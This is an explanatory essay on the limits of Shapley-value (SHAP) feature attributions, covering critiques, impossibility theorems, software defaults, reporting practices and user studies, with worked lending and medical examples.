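To show how much depends on additivity, they describe a rule that drops it but still satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property. The rule gives nothing to features that never affect the output and divides the total equally among the rest. In the bank example, income, debt and missed payments would get 10 points each instead of 8, 10 and 12.

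Splitting credit equally is useless for a linear model because it ignores the weights, and additivity rules it out. But Shapley values also split credit equally in the earlier model that multiplies its features, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values can be as uninformative there as an equal split is for a linear model. The critics' new game also splits credit equally for a linear model when the tolerance is zero, as the table above shows.

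Additivity is useful when the task involves adding games, as in SAGE. Likewise, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so with the same removal rule its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values. An applicant who wants one prediction explained isn't adding games, so the uniqueness theorem gives them no reason to prefer Shapley values to another rule. A defender of Shapley values here needs an argument based on the applicant's question.

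### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues then ask whether Shapley values serve the people who receive them. They consider three reasons for wanting explanations, which they take from work by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. An explanation can show respect for the person affected, help that person get a different result, or let people debate whether the model's rules are justified.

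On the first, they rely on Tim Miller's review of social science research, which found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares the model's output with its average, which may be a value nobody expected. For example, the average output for the warning light is 3/16, but the light is always either on or off. The reply meets this objection because the bank can use a colleague's values as the baseline if an applicant expected the same result as that colleague.

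Choosing a baseline doesn't settle which causes to mention. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature when asked why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, because the temperature is necessary for long wings and neither mutation is.

The case of a beetle with both mutations has the same structure as the glove game, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Removing one feature at a time gives 1 for temperature and 0 for each mutation, which matches what people say. A different summary rule therefore solves the problem.

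Suppose a beetle has only one of the mutations, and the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at an ordinary temperature. The long wings then need both the temperature and the mutation, so the two features are interchangeable. Any rule that treats interchangeable features alike, including the Shapley value, must give them equal scores. Kumar and colleagues report that people would still prefer the temperature as the explanation, even when they know which mutation was responsible. That preference draws on knowledge of other beetles, which this game leaves out.

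The second purpose is to help people act. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so their x has a Shapley value of 2. They might notice that their x is above average and has a positive Shapley value, and try to raise it further. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, so any change to x would lower the output.

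The score is a correct comparison with the average, and according to the reply, the person needs another method, such as a search for changes that would improve the result. On this view the Shapley value isn't false, but it doesn't help the person. The new game doesn't help either, because it would give x a score of 1 without showing which way to move it.

The third purpose is to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues list questions a data scientist might have, including whether something went wrong in processing a feature's data, whether the model relies on accidental correlations, whether it is biased, and whether dropping a feature would improve accuracy. They doubt that Shapley values answer any of these directly.

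The earlier matching of methods to questions is largely consistent with the counterexamples, since it used summary rules other than Shapley values for dropping a feature and for detecting a proxy. A removal-based score might prompt someone to look for a processing error, but it can't establish that one occurred.

Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still used it to decide whether a model was ready. Pluralists attribute such mistakes to misuse. That defends the mathematics, but if misuse is common, its frequency also supports Kumar and colleagues' warning against using Shapley values as a general tool.

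| Criticism | Pluralist reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones | Sufficiency and average effect are different questions | A chart labelled "importance" doesn't tell readers which question it answers |
| Explanations need a game based on sufficiency | That game is one more choice of model behaviour | Users must choose a tolerance and the inputs to check |
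| Additivity has no clear meaning for a single prediction | It is useful when we average over cases or models | Uniqueness alone is no reason to use Shapley values |
| People want to know why this happened rather than that | A chosen reference case can serve as the baseline | People may prefer one cause even when the scores are equal |
| Scores don't show what to change | That question needs another method | A refused applicant still needs an answer |
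| Scores don't show whether a model is acceptable | Other comparisons address particular worries | Those comparisons mostly don't need Shapley values |

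## Which questions can such scores not answer?

The counterexamples so far showed that a Shapley value can differ from the number someone expected. A refused applicant might instead ask whether the bank's model would predict a lower risk if their income were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, without further assumptions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to answer such questions better than a coin flip. The final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in January 2024.

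### Two models, one score

Suppose two models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x, each take a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want to explain their outputs at x = 1/2. Both models output 1/2 at this point, which is also their average output. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output, so it is 0 for both models. But if x rises to 0.6, the output of f rises to 0.6 and the output of g falls to 0.4.

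The score of 0 is correct because the output is exactly average, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens when x changes. Other scores can mislead them. At x = 0.3, f has a score of −0.2, although raising x would raise the output. The score of f is negative for every x below 1/2, so its sign gives the wrong direction half the time.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, which is the efficiency property under another name. Linearity concerns models that are sums of functions of one feature each. A method is linear if each feature's score in such a model depends only on that feature's own function. For these models, the two properties together fix the score of feature j:

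φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties. Conditional removal can break the second, as when it gave X2 a score of 0.2 in a model whose output was X1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore doesn't cover conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP can still have the same limitation, because conditional and marginal removal give the same scores when the features are independent, and the example with f and g applies to both.

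The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For each of the behaviours near x that we want to tell apart, the class must include models that behave that way near x and follow other straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Now suppose someone sees the scores and has to say whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Their sensitivity is the chance that they say "rises" when it does, for the least favourable rising model. Their specificity is the chance that they say "falls" when it does, for the least favourable falling model. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets ½ for each. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores,

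sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

So a rule can do better on rising models only by doing worse on some falling ones.

### Why the scores fit either answer

The proof builds models that behave differently near x but have the same scores. Two tent-shaped functions are an example. The first rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 0.6 at t = 0.6, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The second is its mirror image, with its peak at t = 0.4. Both output 0.5 at x = 1/2 and average 0.3, so both have a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, but the first is rising at this point and the second is falling.

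Whatever the model's behaviour near x, we can also give it any score by changing the model only far from x. For example, if we lower the right-hand end of the first tent from 0 to −1, its average falls by 0.2 and its score rises to 0.4.

With several features, we add up one function per feature. Linearity lets us adjust each function separately, so we can match a whole list of scores while choosing which features push the output up near x. A person who sees the same scores for two models must say "rises" with the same probability p for both. If one model rises and the other falls, they are right with probability p about the first and 1 − p about the second, which add up to 1.

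### Not a clash of axioms

This theorem is about what users can't infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP with marginal removal. Later work sometimes misdescribes it, as when Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that when two features are nearly identical, no ranking can follow each model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. Equally accurate models can rely on either feature, so a ranking that follows each model will flip when we retrain. A ranking that never flips is wrong about some of the models unless it declares a tie. This is a problem for someone who wants one stable ranking, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a single fixed model.

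*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarizes their result as showing that linear models can't accurately capture complex ones. The examples above don't fit that description. The function f(t) = t is a straight line, and the score divides its output exactly. The difficulty is that the reader doesn't know which model produced the score. A separate theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* shows that single-feature scores fail on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and the paper proposes scoring groups instead.

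### How trained networks behave

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained neural networks. They used attribution scores to find changes that would improve a person's result (recourse) and to detect features the model should not rely on (spurious features). They measured performance with ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases found against the share of other cases wrongly flagged. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing.

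This suggests that the failure isn't confined to models built to cause it. But an ROC curve usually comes from moving a threshold along the score, so it tests only the raw score, and a reader may have other information. In the earlier linear lending model, an applicant with an income of $30,000 had a score of +10 points because the average income was $50,000. The score alone doesn't show whether a raise would increase or lower the risk. If the applicant also knows the average income and that the model is linear, they can divide 10 by −20, their income minus the average in thousands of dollars, and find that each extra $1,000 changes the risk by −0.5 points. A raise of $5,000 would then lower it by 2.5 points. For an applicant with exactly average income, the score and the difference from the average are both 0, so the division fails, as in the example with f and g.

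Xie and Al-Moubayed found that the average SHAP scores for their linear probe did not predict the direction of effects inside a trained language model, but the probe's weights had a rank correlation of 0.41 with that direction.

*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), a climate study, treats the sign of SHAP scores as a possible guide to how outputs respond when features change. It describes a measure that multiplies each score by the sign of the feature's difference from its average, then averages the results over the data. This measure never gives the wrong sign if the model is a sum of functions that each only rise or only fall. But it describes a trend over the whole dataset, so if the output rises overall but dips around one case, the measure will be wrong about that case.

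### Change and removal

Pluralists can accept the theorem without changing their position, because a Shapley value compares the model's output with its output when features are missing. The applicant asked what a small change would do if everything else stayed the same. These are different questions, and nobody should expect to answer both with one number.

This reply is correct, but the theorem limits its use. An answer to one question may still be useful evidence about another, as a person's height helps us guess their weight. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for rich classes of models, the scores are not guaranteed to provide such evidence about local change. A user who wants to treat them as evidence has to make an assumption about the model that the scores can't confirm.

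Some assumptions also make the scores unnecessary. Suppose the bank guarantees that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. The applicant then knows, without seeing any attribution, that earning more can't hurt.

### How simple does the model have to be?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* which assumptions are enough for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models a user considers possible and discard those that disagree with the prediction for the case at hand. They then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the remaining group of models less flexible. They measure flexibility with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a group can match random labels on randomly drawn points.

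By this standard, SHAP with marginal removal is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other points using regions small enough to exclude those inputs. The scores rule out many trees, but the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on the sample.

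More surprisingly, the same holds for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. In these models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to this prediction exactly. But if the function for a feature such as income can jump without limit, knowing its value at one income doesn't help us predict its value at the next.

SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, but any reduction in flexibility counts as informative, however small. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million regions, and a SHAP explanation might remove almost none of the uncertainty about them. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals.

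They also overstate the negative result when they write that users can't deduce any tangible information from uninformative explanations. Since the scores add up to the output minus the average, anyone who has the scores and the prediction can calculate the model's average output. This average may interest an applicant who wants to know how their risk compares with other people's, but it doesn't help predict the output for another input.

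Explanations are more informative when they include a guarantee about the model's decisions across a region of inputs. An anchor is a rule such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments". If every applicant who meets the rule gets the same decision, and at least some applicants meet it, the anchor is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP scores don't include such a guarantee, but whoever provides the scores can add one.

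### A plot that rises while the prediction falls

SHAP scores that rise with age across patients don't show how the model's prediction for one patient would change if that patient were older. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients' scores rises with age, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, however, raising the patient's age in the model while holding everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk, even though the scores rise with age.

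A small model shows how this can happen. Let a be a patient's age in decades above the average, and let b be 1 for patients who get chest pain during exercise and −1 for those who don't. At every age, half the patients have the pain. The model outputs a + 1.5ab. The table gives the Shapley values under marginal removal for patients without the pain.

| Years above average age | Output | Score of age | Score of chest pain |
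|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

For these patients, the model's output falls as age rises, but the score for age rises. This happens because Shapley values assign half of the joint effect of age and chest pain to chest pain, and that half contains much of the fall. A doctor who looked only at the plot for age would get the direction wrong, even if the plot included only patients without chest pain.

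The plot is reliable if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of one feature each. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for a group of similar patients. If, within the group, other features contribute a variance of at most ε to each of the d features' scores, an additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The bound is loose when there are many features. If other features shift each of ten scores by about one percentage point, the bound allows a typical error of ten points.

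The proposed card therefore includes a direct check. For each of 50 similar patients, the provider changes the age, reruns the model and records how far the prediction moves. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as a forecast of how a different age would change the prediction. But the lines come from running the model, so they would be just as useful without the SHAP plot.

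### Asking the model

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to define their task concretely and then run the model on the inputs that matter for it, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods. The bank can find out whether an extra $5,000 of income would lower the predicted risk by entering the new income and comparing the new output with the original.

Questions about many possible changes take more runs of the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an applicant's postcode can shift their predicted risk by more than one point. The auditor draws postcodes at random and runs the model with each. If 5 percent of postcodes shift it that much, the chance of missing all of them in n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent at 90 runs.

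Direct querying still requires assumptions. If only one postcode in 10,000 has an effect, 90 runs will almost certainly miss it, but the auditor can calculate that risk in advance and reduce it with more runs. Computing the same SHAP scores more precisely would not settle the question for the applicants in the theorem, because even the exact scores are consistent with both answers.

### Does the framework warn the user?

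Covert and colleagues' three choices don't depend on what the user wants to know, so the software will return scores even when those scores can't answer the user's question. The axioms don't help users notice this. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that a method keeps all its game-theoretic properties whatever removal rule we use and whatever model behaviour is being explained.

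Describing the two situations to be compared before choosing a method makes it easier to notice when the method makes a different comparison. For example, an applicant may want to compare their current income with an income $5,000 higher, but ordinary SHAP compares their current application with an average over other people's applications.

The framework can express the applicant's question if we use baseline removal with the higher income as the reference value, take one prediction as the behaviour, and remove only income. The theorem's construction no longer works, because it changes the model at distant inputs that this comparison doesn't reach. But the resulting method is just to run the model at both incomes and subtract one prediction from the other, which doesn't require a theory of attribution.

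A nonzero score does not show that a feature is associated with the outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular methods, including both marginal and conditional SHAP, give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no association with the outcome but help a model correct another feature. For example, suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a nonzero Shapley value, although its reading alone carries no information about the signal. To test for an association, we can train a model on the second sensor alone and see whether it predicts better than a model with no features.

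Once users state their question this precisely, most need a comparison between two runs or two models rather than an attribution method. The exception is users who want to divide a total, such as a 30-point rise in predicted risk, among several features. They need a summary rule because no single comparison produces that division.

Scores may also help when a researcher doesn't know which question to ask. Xie and Al-Moubayed's language model had 32,768 internal features. A researcher could test each one directly, but testing every pair would take about 537 million interventions. Attribution scores could supply a shortlist, but the researcher would still need to run the model on the candidates, and the shortlist may omit the pair that matters.

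## Who makes the choices, and can they make them well?

A data scientist can get a full set of SHAP scores without choosing a removal rule or a model behaviour, because the software has a default for both. Critics of the pluralist reply say that it leaves the hard part of explanation to users, but in practice the software's developers make these choices for many users.

### What the software does by default

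The tree model explainer in the current version of SHAP has a removal setting called "auto". The software uses marginal removal if the user supplies background data (a sample of cases from which to draw values for the removed features). If the user supplies only the model, it uses the other rule for trees, which follows their branches. The developers added this setting in March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

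The two rules can give very different scores. Suppose a tree outputs 1 (refusal) for applicants who have both a low income and a high debt. It checks income first, then debt. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have a high debt, and 90 percent have both or neither. The table shows the Shapley values for a refused applicant.

| What the user supplies | Removal rule | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
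| The model and background data | Marginal | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Only the model | Following the tree's branches | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The rules give different values for keeping only income. Marginal removal draws the debt from all applicants, half of whom have high debt, so the value is 0.5. But only applicants with a low income reach the tree's debt check, and 90 percent of them have high debt, so the second rule gives 0.9. If the tree checked debt first, it would refuse the same people, but the scores in the second row would swap. A user who left out the data could conclude that income mattered six times as much as debt, even though the refusal depends on both in the same way.

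The default model behaviour also varies. The tree explainer uses the model's raw output, which is a probability for a random forest from the scikit-learn library but log-odds for a classifier from the XGBoost library. So a bank that compares the two models may be comparing scores in different units.

For tabular data, SHAP's standard removal tool by default takes a random sample of 100 background cases if it receives more than that. Since May 2026 it has logged a message when it does this, but Python programs don't normally display messages at that level. In the earlier linear lending model, each extra $1,000 of income lowered the predicted risk by half a point. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, the average income of 100 random cases will typically be off by about $2,000, which moves the score for income by one point. With ten cases, the typical error is about three points.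 *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that in neural networks, both the scores for single cases and the overall ranking of features fluctuated in this way.

Using more cases reduces this error. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that replacing the background data also changes the quantity the software estimates. Averaging over approved applicants makes a different comparison from averaging over all applicants, however many cases each average includes.

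The developers have reasons for their defaults. The tree explainer's documentation cites the causal argument of Janzing and colleagues for marginal removal, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used packages also use marginal removal. The paper also notes that a carefully chosen game can suit the scores to a particular application, but developers have to set a default without knowing the application.

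### What published studies report

A reader could work out which question a study answered if it reported these settings. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* reviewed 76 studies published between 2017 and 2023, of which 63 used SHAP. Of the studies that used SHAP or LIME, only one reported the settings its authors had chosen by rule of thumb. That count covers settings in general, so it is only indirect evidence about removal rules. The review also found that authors seldom justified choosing SHAP. Some studies ranked features by both SHAP and the permutation test, and the two rankings often differed, but the authors rarely discussed why.

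*CLE-SH* (2024) surveyed recent medical papers and found similar gaps. Many papers showed only some of the features in their SHAP charts, and just 15 percent of these used a feature selection method. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did so for a purpose other than checking them.

Many researchers also use the scores to answer questions about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5 percent of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data behind it. One study used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer.

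Wang and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. The explanations were often right on average, but some got the direction or relative importance of the features badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. So the misuse that pluralists blame for such mistakes is common even in published research.

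*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, a 2026 study on synthetic data, shows that better reporting is possible. It states that it used 200 background cases, and it also redrew those cases and partly retrained the network 20 times. The rankings of the top 20 features had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. That should reassure readers that the ranking is stable, but a score for the wrong comparison can be just as stable, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking answers a hospital's question.

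### How data scientists settle disagreements

In an early user study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. According to the summary in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the study found that data scientists did not understand the tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

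Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One gave the example of a refused loan, where bankruptcy pushed the prediction towards refusal according to one method and away from it according to another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in a given position for less than a tenth of the top 11 positions.

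Much of this disagreement was between methods that answer different questions, as the pluralist reply would predict. On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the output.

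Few users settled disagreements by asking which question they wanted to answer. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding a model's mistakes, because an accurate explanation of a mistake may look wrong.

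Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of people who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work either used arbitrary rules to resolve them or didn't know how to. Only 14 people were in this group. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were to the model.

The study is also limited as evidence about the pluralist reply, because the researchers asked people which explanation they would rely on without saying what they would use it for. Participants could answer "it depends", which was arguably the best answer. The study shows that many people will choose an explanation without a purpose in mind, but not how well they would choose with one.

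### Does the choice affect decisions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the 2026 audit, tested whether the choice of removal rule helps people make decisions. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

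The researchers compared eight removal rules and kept everything else on the screen the same. The table gives odds ratios for five of them. In the first two columns, a ratio of 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation. In the third, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| Removal rule | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
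| Baseline of the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each missing value drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No removal rule reliably improved participants' accuracy, but conditional removal raised the odds of higher confidence by 58 percent. According to the audit, this could lead people to trust a model too much. The strongest predictor of a participant's mistakes was the model's error, which the explanations did little to help people notice.

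These results are less certain than the audit's summary suggests. For the rule with the highest accuracy, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. The increase in confidence for marginal removal could easily be chance, although the summary says that explanations consistently increased confidence. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but a finding that explanations don't help would do little to promote the company.

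Companies do give such charts to people who review cases, so the test fairly reflected how the charts are used. That answers an objection a defender of the pluralist reply could raise, that the participants had to judge the case, whereas these scores explain the model's output, right or wrong. The participants also couldn't change any settings, and someone else's choice of removal rule affected how sure they felt.

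There is less evidence about doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanations, most often from SHAP. Few of these studies connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

### Who could make the choices instead?

One remedy is to make researchers state their choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for authors to report the assumptions behind their scores. For the bank, a report might state that the scores explain log-odds, use marginal removal with 100 applicants from last year, and divide the difference with Shapley values. Another data scientist could then repeat the analysis or object to it, but a refused applicant would probably learn little from the statement. Sarpong and Commey don't list a trial of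 the checklist among their contributions.

Software developers could instead tie defaults to uses, with a menu that offers "explain a refusal" and "find a column to drop" in place of technical names for removal rules. Users wouldn't need to learn the theory, but developers would have to decide what each use requires. The 2026 audit comes closest to testing such defaults, and it found no clearly best option even for the single task of reviewing risky cases. It recommends marginal and conditional removal, among others, for clarity, but also warns that conditional removal inflates confidence.

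Software could also ask users to specify their question before it computes anything. K-Dense's *shap skill*, a set of instructions for AI agents that run SHAP, has a section called "Start With the Estimand" before its section on background data. An estimand is the exact quantity that someone wants to estimate. An agent following such instructions could ask the bank manager which two situations to compare. If it guessed instead, the manager would be relying on another default.

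Professions could set standards for their own members. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, a 2026 article, recommends that cancer researchers group correlated features, use conditional SHAP where feasible and report how much the scores vary. Reporting the variation is useful for any question, but conditional SHAP would be wrong for a hospital that wants to know which measurements its model uses, because it can credit measurements the model ignores.

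Regulators can choose the comparison themselves. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, which contains this rule, describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons in a credit-scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The commentary therefore narrows the choice of baseline but leaves part of it to the lender.

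Another remedy is to make the choice matter less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. If several removal rules gave the same scores, users wouldn't have to pick one. But the model might become less accurate, and users still couldn't use the scores to answer a question that none of the methods addresses, such as what an applicant should change.

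Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to learn about the world train several equally accurate models and check whether the explanations agree. In the simulations, agreement was a good sign that the scores reflected the features' true importance. This is evidence that the check can identify unreliable scores, but not that people who use it make better decisions. It also wouldn't help an auditor, who needs to know about the one model the bank uses.

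### Is this just choosing an estimand?

Defenders of the pluralist reply can say that every statistical method requires someone to choose an estimand. Suppose a drug cures 60 percent of the patients who take it, 20 percent recover without it, and a quarter of the patients who receive a prescription never take the drug. If those patients are otherwise like the rest, prescribing the drug raises the cure rate by 30 points, while taking it raises the rate by 40. A health service planning its budget needs the first number, and a patient who is sure to take the drug needs the second. Clinical trials are still meaningful even though there are two answers.

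The comparison with drug trials is a good reply to anyone who expects an explanation method to work without a stated question. But it also shows that users of attribution methods usually lack the safeguards of a well-run trial. In such a trial, the researchers write down what they will measure before they see the results, and other specialists check the plan, so patients don't need to know what an estimand is. The health-record studies rarely reported even the settings of their explanation methods.

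The two kinds of result also look different to the people who receive them. "Cure rate among patients who were prescribed the drug" states the comparison, whereas a typical SHAP chart lists features with a bar for each. In the audit's fraud data, the chart showed four of the 54 features in each case. A doctor or a refused applicant who sees such a chart didn't make the choices behind it and can't tell what they were. The charge that the reply burdens users is therefore stronger for the person who receives the chart than for the data scientist who runs the software.

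### Choosing the flattering explanation

Freedom of choice is also useful to anyone with something to hide. Suppose a linear model lowers the predicted risk by 0.5 points for each extra $1,000 of income and by 0.4 points for each year of age, and raises it by 0.5 points for each extra $1,000 of debt. It predicts a 40 percent risk for a 25-year-old who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000. The bank can compare this applicant with three groups:

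| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Average age | Score of income | Score of debt | Score of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000 | $15,000 | 45 | 10 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Applicants the bank only just approved | $40,000 | $8,000 | 43 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Applicants under 30 | $32,000 | $10,000 | 26 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |

The main reason for the high risk is income with the first group, age with the second and debt with the third. All the scores are correct Shapley values for the same model and applicant. A bank that didn't want to discuss age could publish the last row, which explains why this applicant seems riskier than other young people.

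The bank wouldn't need to tamper with the model, and its explanation would pass a faithfulness test that used the same comparison group. The bank could even defend itself with the pluralist reply, since the scores do answer a definite question. Its fault is choosing that question after seeing the answers, or letting the applicant believe it was the one they had asked.

Requiring the bank to choose its comparison group in advance would prevent the first problem. A plain label on the chart, such as "compared with other applicants under 30", would reduce the second by showing the applicant why age seems to matter so little. Neither would stop a bank from choosing a convenient group at the start and using it for everyone. To detect that, a regulator would need access to the model so that it could choose its own comparison group.
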